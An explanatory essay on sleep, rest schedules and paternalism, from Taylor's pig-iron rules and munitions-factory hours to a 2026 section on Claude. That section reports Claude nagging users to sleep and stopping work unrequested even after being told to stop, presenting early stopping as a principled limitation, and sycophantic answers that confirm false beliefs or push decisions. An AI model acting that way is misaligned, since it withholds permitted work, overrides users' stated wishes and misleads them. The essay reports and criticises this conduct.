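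Avery and colleagues also asked the students who had missed targets why. Many gave more than one reason, with 65% saying they couldn't resist something they would rather do, such as watching Netflix, and 60% saying they had homework, cleaning or someone to care for. Each of these was the most important reason for 47.5% of the students, and the other 5% had misjudged how long a task would take. The study mostly emphasizes weak self-control. But someone who stays up to look after a friend hasn't necessarily failed to do what they wanted, and a tracker would record that night the same way as a night spent watching Netflix.

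Students who slept little were also poor judges of how much they slept. The average survey answer, 6.81 hours, was almost exactly right, but 47% of students who slept less than seven hours overstated their sleep by at least half an hour, compared with 11% of the rest. In the last round, students were offered payment for accurately predicting their sleep over the next two weeks. They predicted 7.5 hours a night and slept 6.9. Among students who received no payments for sleeping, wearing a tracker made no significant difference to what they reported. Developers who checked only the average answer would miss the errors of the students who slept least.

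### Going to bed later than intended

Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014), in *Bedtime procrastination*, introduced that term for failing to go to bed at the intended time when no outside circumstances prevent it. The definition fits some of these late nights, but it excludes the student with a sick friend. It also depends on the person's own intention, so someone who means to stay up until three, and does, isn't procrastinating, however tired they are the next day.

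People usually put off things they dislike, yet they also put off sleep, which most people like. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* raises this puzzle and suggests that body clocks may be part of the reason, since people who are naturally alert in the evening seem to report putting off sleep more. If so, some people who seem weak-willed are trying to keep to a timetable that doesn't suit them, and going to bed earlier might leave them lying awake.

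People who procrastinate tend to sleep less and, to a lesser extent, to be less satisfied with their lives. In the German study *Sleepless in Germany*, each extra point on a questionnaire about putting off bedtime was associated with about 22 minutes less sleep a night, but differences in procrastination accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in life satisfaction. *Bedtime procrastination and psychological distress in university students* pooled 14 studies of more than 20,000 students and found a correlation of 0.34 between bedtime procrastination and distress, though results varied widely across studies. These correlations can't establish that late nights cause the distress, because anxious people also have trouble going to bed.

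The research does support a modest form of help. If a person said at noon that they wanted to be asleep by midnight, an assistant that reminded them at half past eleven would be helping them do what they had said they wanted. It could do this without a theory of how much sleep people should have, though it would need to know whether they still wanted to be asleep by midnight and whether something had come up.

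### How far one recommendation fits everyone

An assistant that did use a theory would probably start from the usual recommendation for adults, seven to nine hours of sleep. *Who gets enough sleep?*, a 2026 German study, gives the standard case for this range, which is that people who regularly sleep less or more have higher rates of several health problems. But illness can also make people sleep unusually long or badly, so it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from the sleep itself.

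*Healthy sleep durations appear to vary across cultures* (Ou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,933 people in 20 countries and found that average sleep ranged from 6 hours 18 minutes in Japan to 7 hours 52 minutes in France. Countries with shorter average sleep did not have significantly worse health. In a separate analysis of 71 countries, shorter average sleep was not associated with more heart disease, more diabetes or shorter lives either.

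Within each country, reported health improved with longer sleep up to a certain point and then declined. The amount of sleep associated with the best reported health differed between countries, but in all 20 it was more than people slept on average. People also reported better health when they slept close to the amount they believed people in their country considered ideal.

Steven Heine, the senior author, told UBC Magazine's *What's a healthy amount of sleep?* that "there is no one-size-fits-all amount of sleep". Laboratory evidence on individuals suggests this is probably true, but his study supports it less firmly than he suggests. With about 250 people per country, its estimates of the healthiest amount are imprecise, and they rely on how long people said they had slept the previous night. A chronic illness can easily cause a short night, but is not itself caused by one. Ou and colleagues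 acknowledge that sleep could affect health or health could affect sleep.

Other recent work also questions universal advice. *Elevating sleep to a global health priority* (2026) argues that current advice on sleep habits mainly reflects Western customs and overlooks practices such as the siesta. In *Preschool sleep recommendations are WEIRD*, Agar (2025) similarly criticises the guideline of 10 to 13 hours for children aged three to five, which comes mostly from research in a few rich countries. Psychologists use *WEIRD* to mean Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

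But replacing the universal number with a national average would be a mistake. Laboratory studies find that people sleep less as they get older, but *Sleep Characteristics and Prevalence of Perceived Insufficient Sleep Across Age Groups* (2025) found that Japanese adults under 60 slept less than older ones. The researchers think this is probably because working-age people are short of time, in a country where overtime is common and the average commute takes 1 hour 19 minutes. Their short nights may reflect work and commuting more than how much sleep they need or want. After enough years, people across the country could come to think of whatever sleep their work allows as a good night's sleep.

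For the person at 1 a.m., each possible guide therefore has a different weakness.

| Guide | What it got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How rested people feel | The first short nights made people sleepier | It barely registered the growing lapses, or the difference between four and six hours in bed |
| What people say they intend | Most students wanted more sleep than they got, and many regretted late nights | Students expected to sleep more than they did, and chose later bedtimes when asked later in the day |
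| What people do | It reflected real demands, such as homework and caring for others | It made late nights that students regretted look the same as ones they had good reason for |
| What experts recommend | Short nights steadily impaired attention in the laboratory | Experts expected benefits from longer nights in Chennai that the trial did not find |

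## Rest schedules designed to raise output

The researchers in Chennai wanted to know whether more sleep would improve poor workers' lives. Managers, by contrast, have often studied rest because tired people produce less. In the best-known case, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor planned the day of labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, including when they sat down.

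### Schmidt and the pig iron

Pig iron is crude iron cast in bars called pigs, which at Bethlehem weighed about 92 pounds each. A labourer picked one up, carried it up a plank and dropped it into a railway car. Taylor writes in *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that a gang of about 75 men was loading 12½ long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) per man per day. He decided that a first-class man ought to load 47 or 48.

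Taylor began with one labourer, whom he called Schmidt and picked partly for his reputation for loving money. Schmidt earned $1.15 a day and would get $1.85 if he obeyed a supervisor all day: "when he tells you to sit down and rest, you sit down". A man with a watch stood over him and told him when to walk and when to rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons. Taylor writes that Schmidt almost never missed that target in three years.

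Taylor argued that Schmidt couldn't have judged his own rest, because he was so eager for the money that he would have worked without pausing and worn himself out by noon. This is plausible, and Van Dongen's volunteers misjudged their own fatigue in a similar way after two weeks of short nights. But Taylor went much further and wrote that a man suited to this work was too stupid to understand the word "percentage".

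The percentage was the share of the day a man could spend holding a weight. For a 92-pound pig of iron it was 43%, which left 57% of the day free of any load. For half a pig it was 58%, and the share rose as the load got lighter, until the load was light enough for a man to carry all day without tiring.

Taylor had looked for such a rule for years. His assistants timed two strong labourers at many kinds of heavy work and converted each day's work into foot-pounds, a unit of energy. He hoped to find that men tired in proportion to the energy they spent, but they didn't. Some jobs exhausted a man working at an eighth of a horsepower, while others left him no more tired at half a horsepower. Two more rounds of experiments failed in the same way. Taylor then gave the records to a colleague, Carl Barth, who plotted every element of the work as curves and concluded that tiredness depended on how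 long a man was under load. A man who stands still holding a pig of iron does no work in the engineer's sense, but his arms tire about as much as if he were walking with it.

That is a sensible idea, but the book doesn't include the measurements behind the exact percentages. In a footnote for sceptics, Taylor gives some arithmetic that uses 42% instead of 43%. A man is under load for 252 of the 600 minutes in a ten-hour day. Loading 47½ tons means carrying 1,156 pigs, at about 0.22 minutes each, which is roughly how long it takes to walk the average 36 feet to the car. The figures are consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that anyone observed them. On these figures, little of the free time was rest in the ordinary sense, since walking back empty-handed at the same pace would take about 250 of the remaining 348 minutes.

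### What the records showed

Schmidt was a real labourer named Henry Noll. According to a historical marker in Bethlehem, described in ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, he loaded 45 tons a day in 1899. But the management historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni found the original report on the job, compared it with Taylor's book, and judged the story largely fictional in "Taylor's Pig-Tale" (1974). Two company employees, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had completed the report in June 1899. They had timed a group of strong men loading at top speed, calculated that this pace would come to more than 70 tons a day, and taken off 40% for rest and delays. The 40% therefore looks more like a round-number guess than the result of a law.

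Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, went back to the primary sources and again called the anecdote "erroneous". A *Letter to the Editor* on how the book came together suggests this may be because the colleague who assembled it took the story from Taylor's talks and embellished it like "a reporter adding color to a dull story". Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* calls the time studies "remarkably haphazard" and argues that their accuracy hardly mattered, because managers, unlike workers, could produce an official-looking figure.

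### Who gained from the extra tons

Even if every number were right, the rule would only explain how to load the most iron. On Taylor's figures, Schmidt loaded 3.8 times as much for 1.6 times the pay, and the company's wage cost fell from 9.2 cents a ton to 3.9. Taylor insisted that the workers gained too, and said he had looked for a pace that a suitable man could maintain for years while thriving. But only about one man in eight could keep up, and the others had to leave the gang. Taylor called this a kindness, since almost all of them got other jobs at Bethlehem.

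Taylor's evidence that the men thrived comes from the company's yard, where similar methods cut the workforce from between 400 and 600 labourers to about 140. An inquiry found only two drinkers among the 140 and reported that many were saving money, but it covered only the men who had stayed. Taylor also believed that a pay rise of up to 60% made such men sober and thrifty, while a larger one made many of them shiftless, since "it does not do for most men to get rich too fast". This belief suited the company because it gave a reason to limit pay rises.

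Schmidt wanted $1.85 a day and got it, so a desire theorist might count him better off. But Taylor admits that he spoke to Schmidt in a way meant to keep his attention on the wages and off what Schmidt would probably have considered "impossibly hard work". Schmidt's agreement is therefore poor evidence of what he would have wanted if he had considered all the facts.

In another of Taylor's cases, about 120 young women worked ten and a half hours a day inspecting steel balls for bicycle bearings. A foreman asked the more influential ones individually whether they could do the same work in ten hours for the same pay, and all agreed. When Taylor put the change to a vote, the women unanimously rejected it. A few months later he shortened the day anyway, in steps, to eight and a half hours, and output rose each time. He also noticed that the inspectors grew nervous after about an hour and a half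 of continuous work, so he made them take four ten-minute breaks a day.

Taylor seems to have been right about the effects of shorter hours, and few people would call them a harm when pay stayed the same. But by the end of his reorganisation, 35 inspectors were doing the work of 120. The ones who stayed earned 80 to 100% more, but sat too far apart to talk easily. By his own account, he laid off many of the most intelligent and hardest-working inspectors because their perception wasn't quick enough. He doesn't say why the inspectors had voted no, but anyone who suspected that faster work would mean fewer jobs had a good reason to do so.

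### Shells and working hours

Better evidence on hours and output comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where many men worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee on munition workers' health collected the factories' records, and the economist John Pencavel reanalysed them almost a century later. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, used 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, about 210 people in all, most of them women. Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, one of his fitted curves gives the extra output as

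126.1 × (H − 49) − 4.533 × (H − 49)²

where H is weekly hours and 126.1 is what an ordinary hour below the threshold adds to his index of output. Dividing the result by 126.1 shows how many ordinary hours the extra time was worth.

| Weekly hours | Hours beyond 49 | Extra output, in ordinary hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 63 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 70 | 21 | 5.1 |

On Pencavel's curve, output peaks at about 63 hours a week, so a minister who wanted only shells would choose a 63-hour week. Someone on piece rates, as most of these workers were, could accept the same curve and still do well to stop sooner. Between 60 and 63 hours, each hour adds only about a tenth of an ordinary hour's output, and so about a tenth of the pay. A woman who would give up half an ordinary hour's pay for an hour off should stop at 56 hours, and one who values an hour off at more than an ordinary hour's pay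 should work less than 49.

In 1916 the committee recommended shorter hours, with a maximum of 60 a week for women, arguing that total output would not fall. It was also right about Sunday rest, since working the same weekly hours without a day off reduced output by about 10%. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours over seven. The workers' interests and the army's coincided until weekly hours fell to 63. Any further cut reduced shell production, so someone who cared only about output had no reason to make it.

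Ethel Osborne, an investigator, recorded the hours and output of 43 women who cut the ends off shell forgings, some of which weighed around 140 pounds. People in the trade generally considered this the hardest job in shell-making, yet output stayed roughly proportional to hours up to 63 a week. More than half of the women worked 45 hours or less, so the evidence about long weeks is thin. If the pattern is real, a theory that justifies rest by its effect on output would give these women less reason to rest than women on lighter work.

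Output records also leave out people who are too ill to work. Another investigator, Thomas Loveday, concluded that long hours, overtime and Sunday work seriously harmed health. Pencavel notes that his own curve describes only those still at work, so it may understate the effects of fatigue. A follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), found that performance suffers later when a long week leaves too little time to recover. The working week that produces the most shells therefore depends on whether one counts them over a week or a year.

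Employers, who had good reason to want more output, also seem to have misjudged how working hours affected it. Pencavel quotes the economist John Hicks, who thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could shorten hours without losing production.

### Breaks people choose and breaks a timer sets

Recent experiments, mostly with students, have compared self-chosen breaks with fixed ones. A common fixed schedule is the Pomodoro technique, which uses a timer to alternate 25 minutes of work with five minutes of rest.

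*Understanding effort regulation* (Biwer et al., 2023) followed 87 students at a Dutch university through one day of their own studying. Some took a six-minute break after every 24 minutes of study or a three-minute break after every 12, and the others took breaks when they liked. The students who chose their own breaks had longer study sessions and longer breaks. They felt more tired and distracted, and less motivated, but the groups didn't differ in how much of their planned work they completed. On this evidence a timer looks better, since students who used one got as much done in less time and felt better.

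Two later studies did not find this advantage. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Self-Regulated, Pomodoro, and Flowtime Break-Taking Techniques Among Students*, Smits, Wenzel and de Bruin (2025) gave 94 students two hours to work on their own tasks. Fatigue rose faster and motivation fell faster with Pomodoro breaks than with self-chosen ones, but the two groups did not differ in overall fatigue, overall motivation or the amount of work completed. A third group, which chose when to take breaks but not how long they lasted, did no better.

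Göksu, Wiradhany and de Bruin (2026), in *When to Take a Break*, had 176 students read the same text about groundwater and climate change and then take a test on it. For half of them, the software switched to a break screen after every 12 minutes of reading. The others clicked a button when they wanted a break. Those who chose their own breaks reported more energy, concentration and motivation, and less distraction. Fatigue and test scores did not differ significantly between the groups, though test scores were slightly higher with fixed breaks.

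The disagreement may arise because the compulsory pause came 12 minutes into a text that takes about 23 minutes to read. Several students complained that it broke their concentration. A student facing a whole day of revision may well need more help with stopping. The researchers also excluded 18 people from the fixed-break group for not following the instructions, and nobody from the other group for that reason, so the comparison leaves out some of those who found the schedule hardest to follow.

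None of the studies found a clear difference in the work done, so a manager who counted only finished tasks could treat the schedules as equivalent. But the students felt different depending on the schedule, and those in Göksu and colleagues' study also preferred choosing their own breaks.

Choosing freely is harder at work. *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians* found that hospital doctors in Vienna averaged less than one break a day, although they were less tired in the half hour after a break than in the hour before it. *Give me a break!*, a review of research on very short breaks, notes that employees may feel pressure to keep working to avoid looking lazy. A doctor who works through lunch may not want to, and software that inferred her preferred schedule from her habits would treat the effects of that pressure as part of her preference.

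### Accuracy and aim

Taylor says that Schmidt was building himself a small house, laying its walls before and after work. If Schmidt had complained that the rests were too short for him to keep up the pace, better measurements could have settled the question. But he might have said that he would rather load 30 tons and have more strength left for the house. No measurement of tons per day could prove him wrong, because he would be objecting to the rule's purpose.

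Anyone who uses research to plan rest can run into the same problem. The munitions figures are probably a fair guide to how hours affected output in those factories, but they don't establish how long anyone should work. An assistant that scheduled an office's breaks to maximise finished documents could predict everyone's fatigue perfectly and still keep them at their desks longer than was good for them. Its accuracy would also make its advice harder to argue with.

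A defender of optimisation can reply that this is a complaint about Taylor's goal, not his method, and that if maximising tons is the mistake, we should maximise wellbeing instead. The factory cases don't rule this out, and Taylor's four compulsory breaks may have been good for the inspectors whatever his motives were.

Such a theory would need far more data than a stopwatch provides, including how people feel during and after work, how their health changes over years, what they earn, and what they do with their free hours. The data would have to cover the seven men in eight who left the gang and the inspectors who lost their jobs, because a study of only those who remained would find that the schedule suits people. They would also have to include results for individuals, since a pace that one man can keep up for years may injure another. And if running one's own day is part of a good life,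 the theory would have to count being told when to sit down as a loss, even when the timing is perfect.

The measurements would then need weights, and hedonists and objective-list theorists would disagree about what those weights should be. Suppose a munitions worker loses some pay by giving up Sunday work but can spend the day with her children. Researchers can measure the pay and the hours, but they would probably have to ask her how much the day is worth to her, and the theory would then rest partly on her preferences.

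## Claude telling users to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's assistant Claude, which had no clock, kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes when they had just got up.

### What users reported

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes months of reports from hundreds of people on Reddit. Some said Claude simply told them to "get some rest". It told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 a.m. and suggested continuing "in the morning".

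PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) reports that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep since at least March, in models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7. In one late-night coding session, Claude tried to stop, saying "your work will be better after some sleep". The user called this "unsolicited bedtime enforcement".

Some people found the messages thoughtful, while others found them annoying, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. PCWorld's writer had never seen one, and these reports don't show how common the messages were, since people who never received one had little reason to post about it.

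Claude's behavior is hardest to defend in the cases where users asked it to stop and it didn't. Some users told it directly, and others put an instruction in their settings, which states a preference about as clearly as anyone can. Claude obeyed some users and kept nagging others. PCWorld suggested an instruction that told Claude not to comment on the user's sleep, energy or wellbeing, or on the time of day, but warned that it might not work.

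### Guesses about the cause

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, posted on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. He didn't say what caused it, and the several explanations other people offered were all conjecture.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may simply be repeating phrases from its training text, which includes a lot about people's need for sleep. That is probably part of the explanation, but the training text includes advice on almost everything, so repetition alone can't explain why Claude gave this advice so often.

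Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI research lab, suggested two other possible causes. One was the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The other was the length of the conversation. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and Derikiants thought Claude might start saying good night when it was close to that limit. This would explain why Claude told people to go to sleep at 8:30 in the morning. Anthropic could test the idea by checking whether the messages depend on the length of the conversation or the time of day.

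The system prompt is a less likely cause. Anthropic could rewrite a prompt without training anything, so McAllister would have had no reason to talk about future models. His answer fits better with a habit learned in training. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) argues that only a new model gets rid of such habits, and that users' rules against them tend to fail. Anthropic also publishes the Claude app's system prompts, so anyone can check them for an instruction about bedtime.

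Some Reddit users suspected that Anthropic had designed Claude to do this, either to protect users' wellbeing or to save computing power by getting them to log off. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and Anthropic had just arranged for much more computing power. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Claude can read the current conversation, where people may well mention that they are tired. McAllister's talk of a fix is better evidence that nobody intended the messages.

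Training Claude to care about users may have produced the habit by accident. Anthropic says that for sensitive conversations, it rewards answers using a combination of people's ratings and its own ideas about Claude's character. A rater who saw a single conversation might well prefer an answer that wished a tired person good night, but wouldn't have to read it several times in one evening, as a user might. This too is conjecture, but habits have spread unexpectedly through training before. According to PCWorld, ChatGPT once mentioned goblins far too often, and OpenAI blamed instructions for a retired "nerdy" personality that had ended up in the training of later models.

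### Later models

Anthropic had not fixed the problem by the end of May. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that people who tried the model before release complained that it stopped too early. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions or, "in a strange recurring issue", told them to go to bed.

Anthropic therefore classed the messages as a kind of hesitation. The same document includes another Claude model's review, which mentions that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. If the bedtime messages are part of that pattern, they may have more to do with ending a task than with the user's sleep, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

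Opus 4.8 also set new highs on Anthropic's measures of supporting users' autonomy and acting in their best interest. Those scores come from about 2,600 test sessions in which one AI system plays the user and another grades the conversation. A simulated user doesn't sleep and doesn't get the same message night after night, so the scores and the complaints can both be accurate. But developers who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model was unusually good at letting people run their own lives.

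Early complaints about the next few models were somewhat different. Anthropic listed preachiness for Claude Sonnet 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, listed a condescending tone, especially in earlier versions. Neither list includes bedtime messages. This is mildly encouraging, but the lists cover only the main themes of informal feedback, and testers may not report a fault that everyone already knows about.

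### What the companies' own rules imply

Besides warning against paternalism, Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, recognises a user's right to make decisions about their own life. It says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. It also counts unrequested lecturing and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions as faults. By these standards, Claude can suggest sleep once to someone who has just said they are exhausted, but it shouldn't do so three times in a night or continue after they have asked it to stop.

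The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also wants people to come back to Claude for the reasons they come back to a trusted person who cares about them, and not out of compulsion. A friend like that might well mention a month of late nights. But the friend would certainly know whether it was morning or night, and would probably know whether you were finishing a thesis or avoiding your family, while Claude may not know either of these things.

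OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has an example very close to the 1 a.m. request. A user wants help staying up all night to code an app and doesn't want to be talked out of it. In OpenAI's recommended answer, the assistant briefly encourages the user to look after themselves and then helps with the app. OpenAI marks an answer that argues against the all-nighter as a mistake. The Model Spec's general rule is that an assistant should briefly point out when a request may conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and then respect the user's decision.

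So the two companies would handle the request in nearly the same way, by raising the concern once and then helping. Anthropic had written this down months before most of the complaints, which suggests that the sleep messages came from a failure to train the model to follow the rule rather than from a bad rule.

### Reminders that people choose and reminders the law requires

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT. During a long session, a message asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can click to keep chatting. OpenAI decides when the message appears.

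Anthropic left that decision to the user. Its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) announced a dashboard where people can set quiet hours or ask for a nudge after a certain amount of use, and described both as "reminders of your own preferences". Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) also reported that they are optional. According to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, users can set different quiet hours for each day of the week and schedule break reminders as often as every 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that neither feature locks anyone out. A person who opens Claude during quiet hours sees a note that they set this time aside, and can click "Continue".

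These reminders are much better than the bedtime messages because the software has a clock, the person picked the hours, and turning them off works. They also resemble the modest help that the sleep research supported. But they may not change much. In Avery and colleagues' study, setting a sleep target without payment had no significant effect, and only people who look for these settings will use them. Anthropic may also have trouble measuring the effect, since Engadget reports that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began building the dashboard.

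California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts those that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

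China's internet regulator proposed a broader requirement in December 2025, when it published draft rules on human-like chatbots for comment. Providers would have to remind any user, adult or child, to pause after two hours of continuous use.

The break reminders in the California and Chinese rules depend on how long someone has been chatting, regardless of the time of day. A fourteen-year-old in California who opens a companion chatbot at three in the morning may not see a reminder until six. Under the Chinese draft, an adult chatting on a free Saturday afternoon would get one after two hours. Lawmakers can at least check whether a company has complied with these rules, which would be difficult if the law required chatbots to judge who needed sleep.

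### When going against someone's wishes is justified

Mill would not have disagreed with California, because he applied his principle only to adults. Besides the argument that people know their own feelings, he gave a practical reason not to overrule adults about their own lives. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and even when the presumptions are right, outsiders are likely to misapply them to individual cases. The presumption that people need sleep at night is sound, but Claude misapplied it when it told users to go to sleep in the morning.

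Mill also described a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built a general theory on cases of this kind in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference with a harmful choice only when the choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. Ignorance, confusion and drunkenness can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism, which allows interference even with the fully voluntary choices of competent adults.

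It is hard to say whether a tired person's choice to stay up is fully voluntary. Van Dongen's volunteers barely noticed how much their attention was deteriorating, so someone on their tenth short night may not know how impaired they are. However, Feinberg thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice's consequences were, the more voluntary it had to be for others to respect it. One more late night is neither very dangerous nor irreversible, so ordinary tiredness shouldn't disqualify anyone from choosing it.

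Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. For example, a patient usually does better to follow a pharmacist's advice on doses than to guess. The test uses the patient's own reasons, so a pharmacist who chose doses to sell more pills would fail it. Taylor would also fail it if Schmidt cared more about his house than about his wages. Raz added in later work that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly.

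The three accounts apply as follows to four things an assistant could do at 1 a.m.

| The assistant | Mill | Feinberg | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information about sleep loss | Allowed | Allowed, and makes the choice more voluntary | Claims no authority, so needs no justification of this kind |
| Reminds the person once | Allowed, like a warning at the bridge | Allowed, as a check that they have noticed the time | Claims no authority |
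| Urges them repeatedly | Entreaty is allowed, but pestering is a nuisance | Hard to justify once they have answered | Has to show better judgement about this person's night |
| Refuses to help | Not compulsion, since they can work without it | A brief pause to check that they mean it, and no more | Has to show better judgement, on a matter that may be theirs to decide anyway |

Mill's entry for refusal may look lenient. He worried mainly about law and public opinion, and he thought people were free to avoid those whose conduct they disliked. A friend who won't help with your report at 1 a.m. takes away nothing you were entitled to. But an assistant with millions of users would affect far more people by refusing to work after midnight. For someone with a deadline and nobody else awake, that refusal would be rather like a law on closing times, which Mill would have wanted justified.

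On the reported facts, Claude's bedtime messages clearly fail Raz's test. Claude often didn't know the time, and it couldn't know how someone had slept or what would happen if their work was late. A future assistant with access to a person's calendar and sleep tracker might predict their tiredness better than they could. Even then, the trial in Chennai is a reason not to assume that better knowledge of sleep leads to better advice, and Raz's later point would still apply. Many people would want to decide for themselves whether to spend a night on a novel that may never sell, even if they decided badly.

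### Calculating when to remind someone

After giving information, a reminder is the mildest of these interventions. A simple calculation can help decide when to give a reminder. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reminder that the person welcomes does them an amount of good b, and one they don't welcome costs them c in annoyance and lost concentration. If p is the chance that they would welcome it, the expected gain from reminding them is

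p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only when p is greater than c / (b + c). If a welcome reminder does three times as much good as an unwelcome one does harm (b = 3, c = 1), then p must exceed 0.25. In that case, an assistant should speak up even when most people would rather it didn't, as long as more than a quarter would welcome it.

Now suppose that 40% of people in a long conversation at 1 a.m. would welcome a reminder to go to bed, but only 4% would during the day. At 1 a.m. the expected gain from a reminder is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.6. If the assistant doesn't know the time, and three in ten long conversations take place at night, then p, the chance that the user would welcome a reminder, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.15. The reminder then has an expected loss of about 0.4. The assistant would need to be at least 58% sure that it was night before saying anything, so telling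 it the time would help more than teaching it more about sleep.

Each repeated reminder is also less likely to be welcome. Of 100 people at 1 a.m., 40 would welcome the first. If half of these 40 go to bed and everyone else stays, 20 of the remaining 80 would welcome a second, so p is 0.25 and the assistant gains nothing on average by giving it. If half of those 20 then leave, only 10 of the remaining 70 would welcome a third reminder, and p is about 0.14.

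An instruction such as "do not remind me" lowers p much more sharply. If, among the same 100 people, 5% of the 40 who would welcome a reminder give this instruction anyway, perhaps out of bravado, and half of the 60 who wouldn't welcome one also give it, that makes 2 people and 30 people. Among these 32, p is 2/32, or about 0.06, far below 0.25, so the calculation agrees with common sense so far.

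But p is ambiguous, because someone who would be irritated by a 1 a.m. reminder to go to sleep might be grateful for it the next morning. The formula doesn't specify which judgement to use.

It also treats the instruction only as evidence about what the person would welcome. Suppose the developers read the research on sleep loss, conclude that they badly underestimated the harm, and raise b from 3 to 20. The threshold falls to 1/21, or just under 0.05. Since 0.06 is higher than that, the assistant should now remind people who have told it not to, even though nothing has changed except the developers' estimate of what is good for those people.

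The developers could respond by raising c, on the grounds that ignoring an instruction is worse than being annoying. With c at 2, the threshold rises to about 0.09 and the assistant keeps quiet. But for any finite c, a high enough estimate of b would lead the assistant to give the reminder again. If c were infinite, the assistant would never give one, even to a user who mentioned that they were about to drive home after two nights without sleep.

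Raz's work suggests a better way to understand the instruction. He called a reason exclusionary if it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. A soldier who accepts an order, for example, doesn't weigh it alongside the arguments for and against the manoeuvre. If people have a right to decide about their own nights, "do not remind me" works in the same way. The assistant should then set aside its estimate of b when the subject is the user's bedtime, but not when it is the drive home, because other people could get hurt.

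Only the person can lift the exclusion. If they regret the late night, the next morning they can set quiet hours. They would then have asked for a reminder at 1 a.m., even though the effects of lost sleep would be the same as the night before.

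## Chatbot answers that people rate highly and may later regret

Some faults please people at first, unlike Claude's bedtime messages, which irritated users straight away and led them to complain. For example, an assistant can tell someone that their ex was entirely to blame, help them write an angry message, and get a thumbs up before the message has had any consequences. Training on that rating reinforces an answer the person may later regret.

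Many answers that people rate highly and may later regret are sycophantic, meaning the assistant agrees with or flatters the user where the evidence does not support it. In others, the assistant makes a decision that the user might have done better to make alone. Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of how often either happens.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's, but this is a rather loose standard with only four steps.

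The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment. In their sense, a conversation disempowers people if it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or gets them to act against their values. They could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly graded the *potential* for each of these.

| Potential for | What happens | A typical severe case |
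|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or invents doubtful claims | It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user asks Claude to rule on who is good or right | It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | It wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how long to wait before sending them |

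Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Milder cases were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

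A few transcripts showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted conspiracy theories kept believing them. These percentages are probably too low, since people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell Claude. The figures for potential harm may well overstate actual harm, because plenty of people who let Claude write an awkward message are presumably glad they did.

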